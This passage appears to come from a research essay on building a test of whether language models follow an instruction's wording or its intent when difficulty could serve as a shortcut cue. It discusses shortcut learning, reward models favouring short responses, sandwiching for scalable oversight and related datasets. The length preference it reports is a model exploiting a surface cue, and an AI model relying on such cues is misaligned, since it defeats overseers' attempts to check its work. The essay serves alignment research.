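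The researchers compared versions of RoBERTa pretrained on different amounts of text. Most could learn the grammatical features when only those features fitted the labels. When a surface feature fitted equally well, the versions pretrained on a billion words or fewer mostly used the surface feature. Only the standard RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, often used the grammatical one. Among the surface features, the models rarely relied on sentence length but often relied on capital letters.

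A few conflicting examples could change the result. On one task, the standard RoBERTa switched to the grammatical rule when 10 of its 10,000 training examples contradicted the surface rule. Models pretrained on less text needed more conflicting examples, and those pretrained on only a million words never fully switched. In Clymer and colleagues' tests of reward models, even 10% conflicting examples did not remove a preference for short responses. So no number of conflicting items is safe to let into training, and researchers should report how many they used.

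For the rounding items, the choice of training cells depends on the question.

| Training cells | Test cells | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Easy agreeing, hard diverging | Easy diverging, hard agreeing | Which rule does the model prefer when both fit? |
| Both easy cells | Both hard cells | Does following intent on easy tables carry over to hard ones? |
| All four | All four, with new subjects and writers | Can the model learn to follow intent when difficulty is no help? |

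Training on the easy items most closely matches the situation of a developer whose supervisors understand only easy tables. If the developer added hard items from specialists where the literal and intended readings differ, but no hard items where they agree, difficulty would again predict that the readings differ.

### Whose difficulty?

The builders could rate difficulty by asking people, by measuring how often people solve the items, or by counting models' errors. These measures often disagree. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models and compared it with common stand-ins for human difficulty. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on one set of maths problems and −0.08 on another. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of 0.34 between people's difficulty ratings of maths problems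 and models' error rates.

The gap between human and model difficulty may widen as models improve. Lugoloobi and Russell's earlier comparison measured human and model difficulty on different problems, but Lugoloobi and colleagues had both measures for the same AMC problems. They used a probe to predict which problems GPT-OSS-20B would fail. As the model reasoned for longer, the correlation between these predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45.

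Those studies concern solving problems, whereas a supervisor has to judge whether an instruction will do damage. The one result on judging is even less encouraging. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), people and seven language models rated 1,600 summaries. Human and model ratings of quality correlated at 0.41, but their correlation on which summaries were hard to judge was only 0.04. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) similarly found that the short exam answers human markers disagreed about were not reliably the ones models marked badly.

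Asking a model to guess what people find hard is a poor substitute for testing people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' difficulty estimates for exam questions agreed more with each other than with students' results, and were too low. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports the same bias in ten models on a Brazilian exam with 1,031 questions.

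For the rounding test, difficulty is best defined as what ordinary supervisors find hard, because their blind spots link difficulty to divergence. But measuring it one item at a time would recreate the link that the design is supposed to break. A supervisor who approves every request to round is right about every table where the literal and intended readings agree and wrong about every table where they diverge, so the agreeing tables would count as easy and the diverging ones as hard.

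The builders should therefore rate the difficulty of each pair as a whole. A pair is easy if most supervisors judge both versions correctly. The builders could also hide the edited column and ask people how hard the table looks, which gives both versions the same rating. They should still check difficulty for the model, for example with a difficulty probe, because the tested model may react to what is hard for it rather than what is hard for the supervisors.

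### Trusted answers for the hard tables

If ordinary supervisors can't judge the hard tables, someone else has to supply the right answers. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to organise this called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed the year before. It uses a task where the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts judge the result only at the end.

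In the rounding test, ordinary supervisors would label the training data, with a model's help if they wanted it. Specialists would write the answers to the hard test items, and nobody would use those answers in training.

Bowman and colleagues' own experiment suggests that help from a model can't replace the specialists. People answering MMLU exam questions averaged 57% alone and 75% with a chatbot. The chatbot's best score by itself was 66%, and experts would score an estimated 90%. Even when the assisted group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time. The conditions were also fairly generous, because participants saw the correct answer after each question.

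A specialist knows what rounding does to a hazard ratio but may not know what the user wants. The user may need a dummy table to test a page layout, for example. It would be safer for the specialist to explain the effect of rounding to whoever wrote the instruction and let them decide.

Researchers can avoid the cost of experts by taking an ordinary task with known answers and making it hard for the supervisor. For example, Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. However, the model receives the same text whether or not the supervisor was in a hurry. This method can therefore show how a model learns from bad labels, but it doesn't create the visible difficulty that a cue rule needs.

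### The nearest existing datasets

No published dataset appears to vary an instruction's apparent difficulty independently of whether its literal and intended readings agree, though several include part of this design.

*XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), the largest relevant collection, contains only diverging items. In each of its 8,115 requests, the user misunderstands their own problem. A language model wrote 6,272 of them using WikiHow articles, and most of the rest came from Stack Overflow and related forums. In one generated request, someone asks how to thicken icing that keeps sliding off their cupcakes, but the icing slides because the cupcakes are still warm. The five models tested offered a solution to the literal request in 57% to 91% of responses and to the underlying problem in 33% to 71%.

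The researchers removed 253 of the 1,994 forum requests because a literal answer would serve them better, so XYBench can't be used to test whether a model redirects people who asked for the right thing. The discarded requests would be a useful start on a set of items whose literal and intended readings agree, since they came from the same sites and someone in each discussion had suspected the same kind of misunderstanding. The researchers didn't sort the requests by difficulty.

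Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, included cases where a rule's wording and purpose agree and cases where they diverge. They asked people and models whether someone had broken a rule, such as a restaurant's ban on dogs to prevent noise. Bringing in a guide dog violates only the wording of that rule, while bringing in a noisy parrot violates only its purpose. Both wording and purpose affected the judgements of people and models, including on cases written after the models' training. However, the study used only four rules, all about everyday situations, and did not vary difficulty.

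In the rounding design, the literal reading of "Round every figure" can only cover more than the user intends. A fuller set would include instructions that literally cover less, such as a request to delete a patient's name from one table when it also appears in another.

### When difficulty really does predict divergence

An obvious objection is that difficult material probably does contain more hidden problems in real use, so a sensible model should be more careful with it. This is right when the model can't tell whether the readings diverge. If p is the chance that they do, leaving the column unrounded is the better choice when

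p > cost of wrongly leaving it / (cost of wrongly leaving it + cost of wrongly rounding it)

If ruining a column is nine times as bad as leaving it untidy, the threshold is 10%. Suppose 30% of hard tables diverge in real use and 5% of easy ones do. A model that couldn't read the column should then depart from the wording on hard tables and follow it on easy ones, which is exactly the cue rule. (Asking the user may be better still.)

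But in the four-cell test, the model can read the column. Once it knows the figures are patients' ages and are safe to round, the 30% no longer matters. The test is fair as long as each item contains enough information to determine the answer.

The builders could also weight the cells to match real use, but a model could then score well by always following the wording. If 900 of every 1,000 requests are easy and the rates of divergence stay the same, that strategy scores 92.5%, compared with 91.9% for the imperfect model from the earlier example and 88.5% for the cue rule. A weighted score therefore needs to account for how serious each of the two mistakes is.

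The objection is more serious for training, because a model trained on all four cells might learn to ignore difficulty even when it is useful. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found a similar problem with a different kind of cue in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained two small models to resist hints such as "I believe the answer is B", using four methods that reward giving the same answer with and without the hint. All four worked, but correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

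Consistency training encourages a model to ignore the hint, whereas the four-cell data would give it the right answers and a column that explains them. The side effect might therefore be smaller, though nobody has tested this. To check, a developer could remove the column's heading from some tables after training and see whether the model is still more reluctant to round the unlabeled figures in a clinical trial than in a list of warm-up times.
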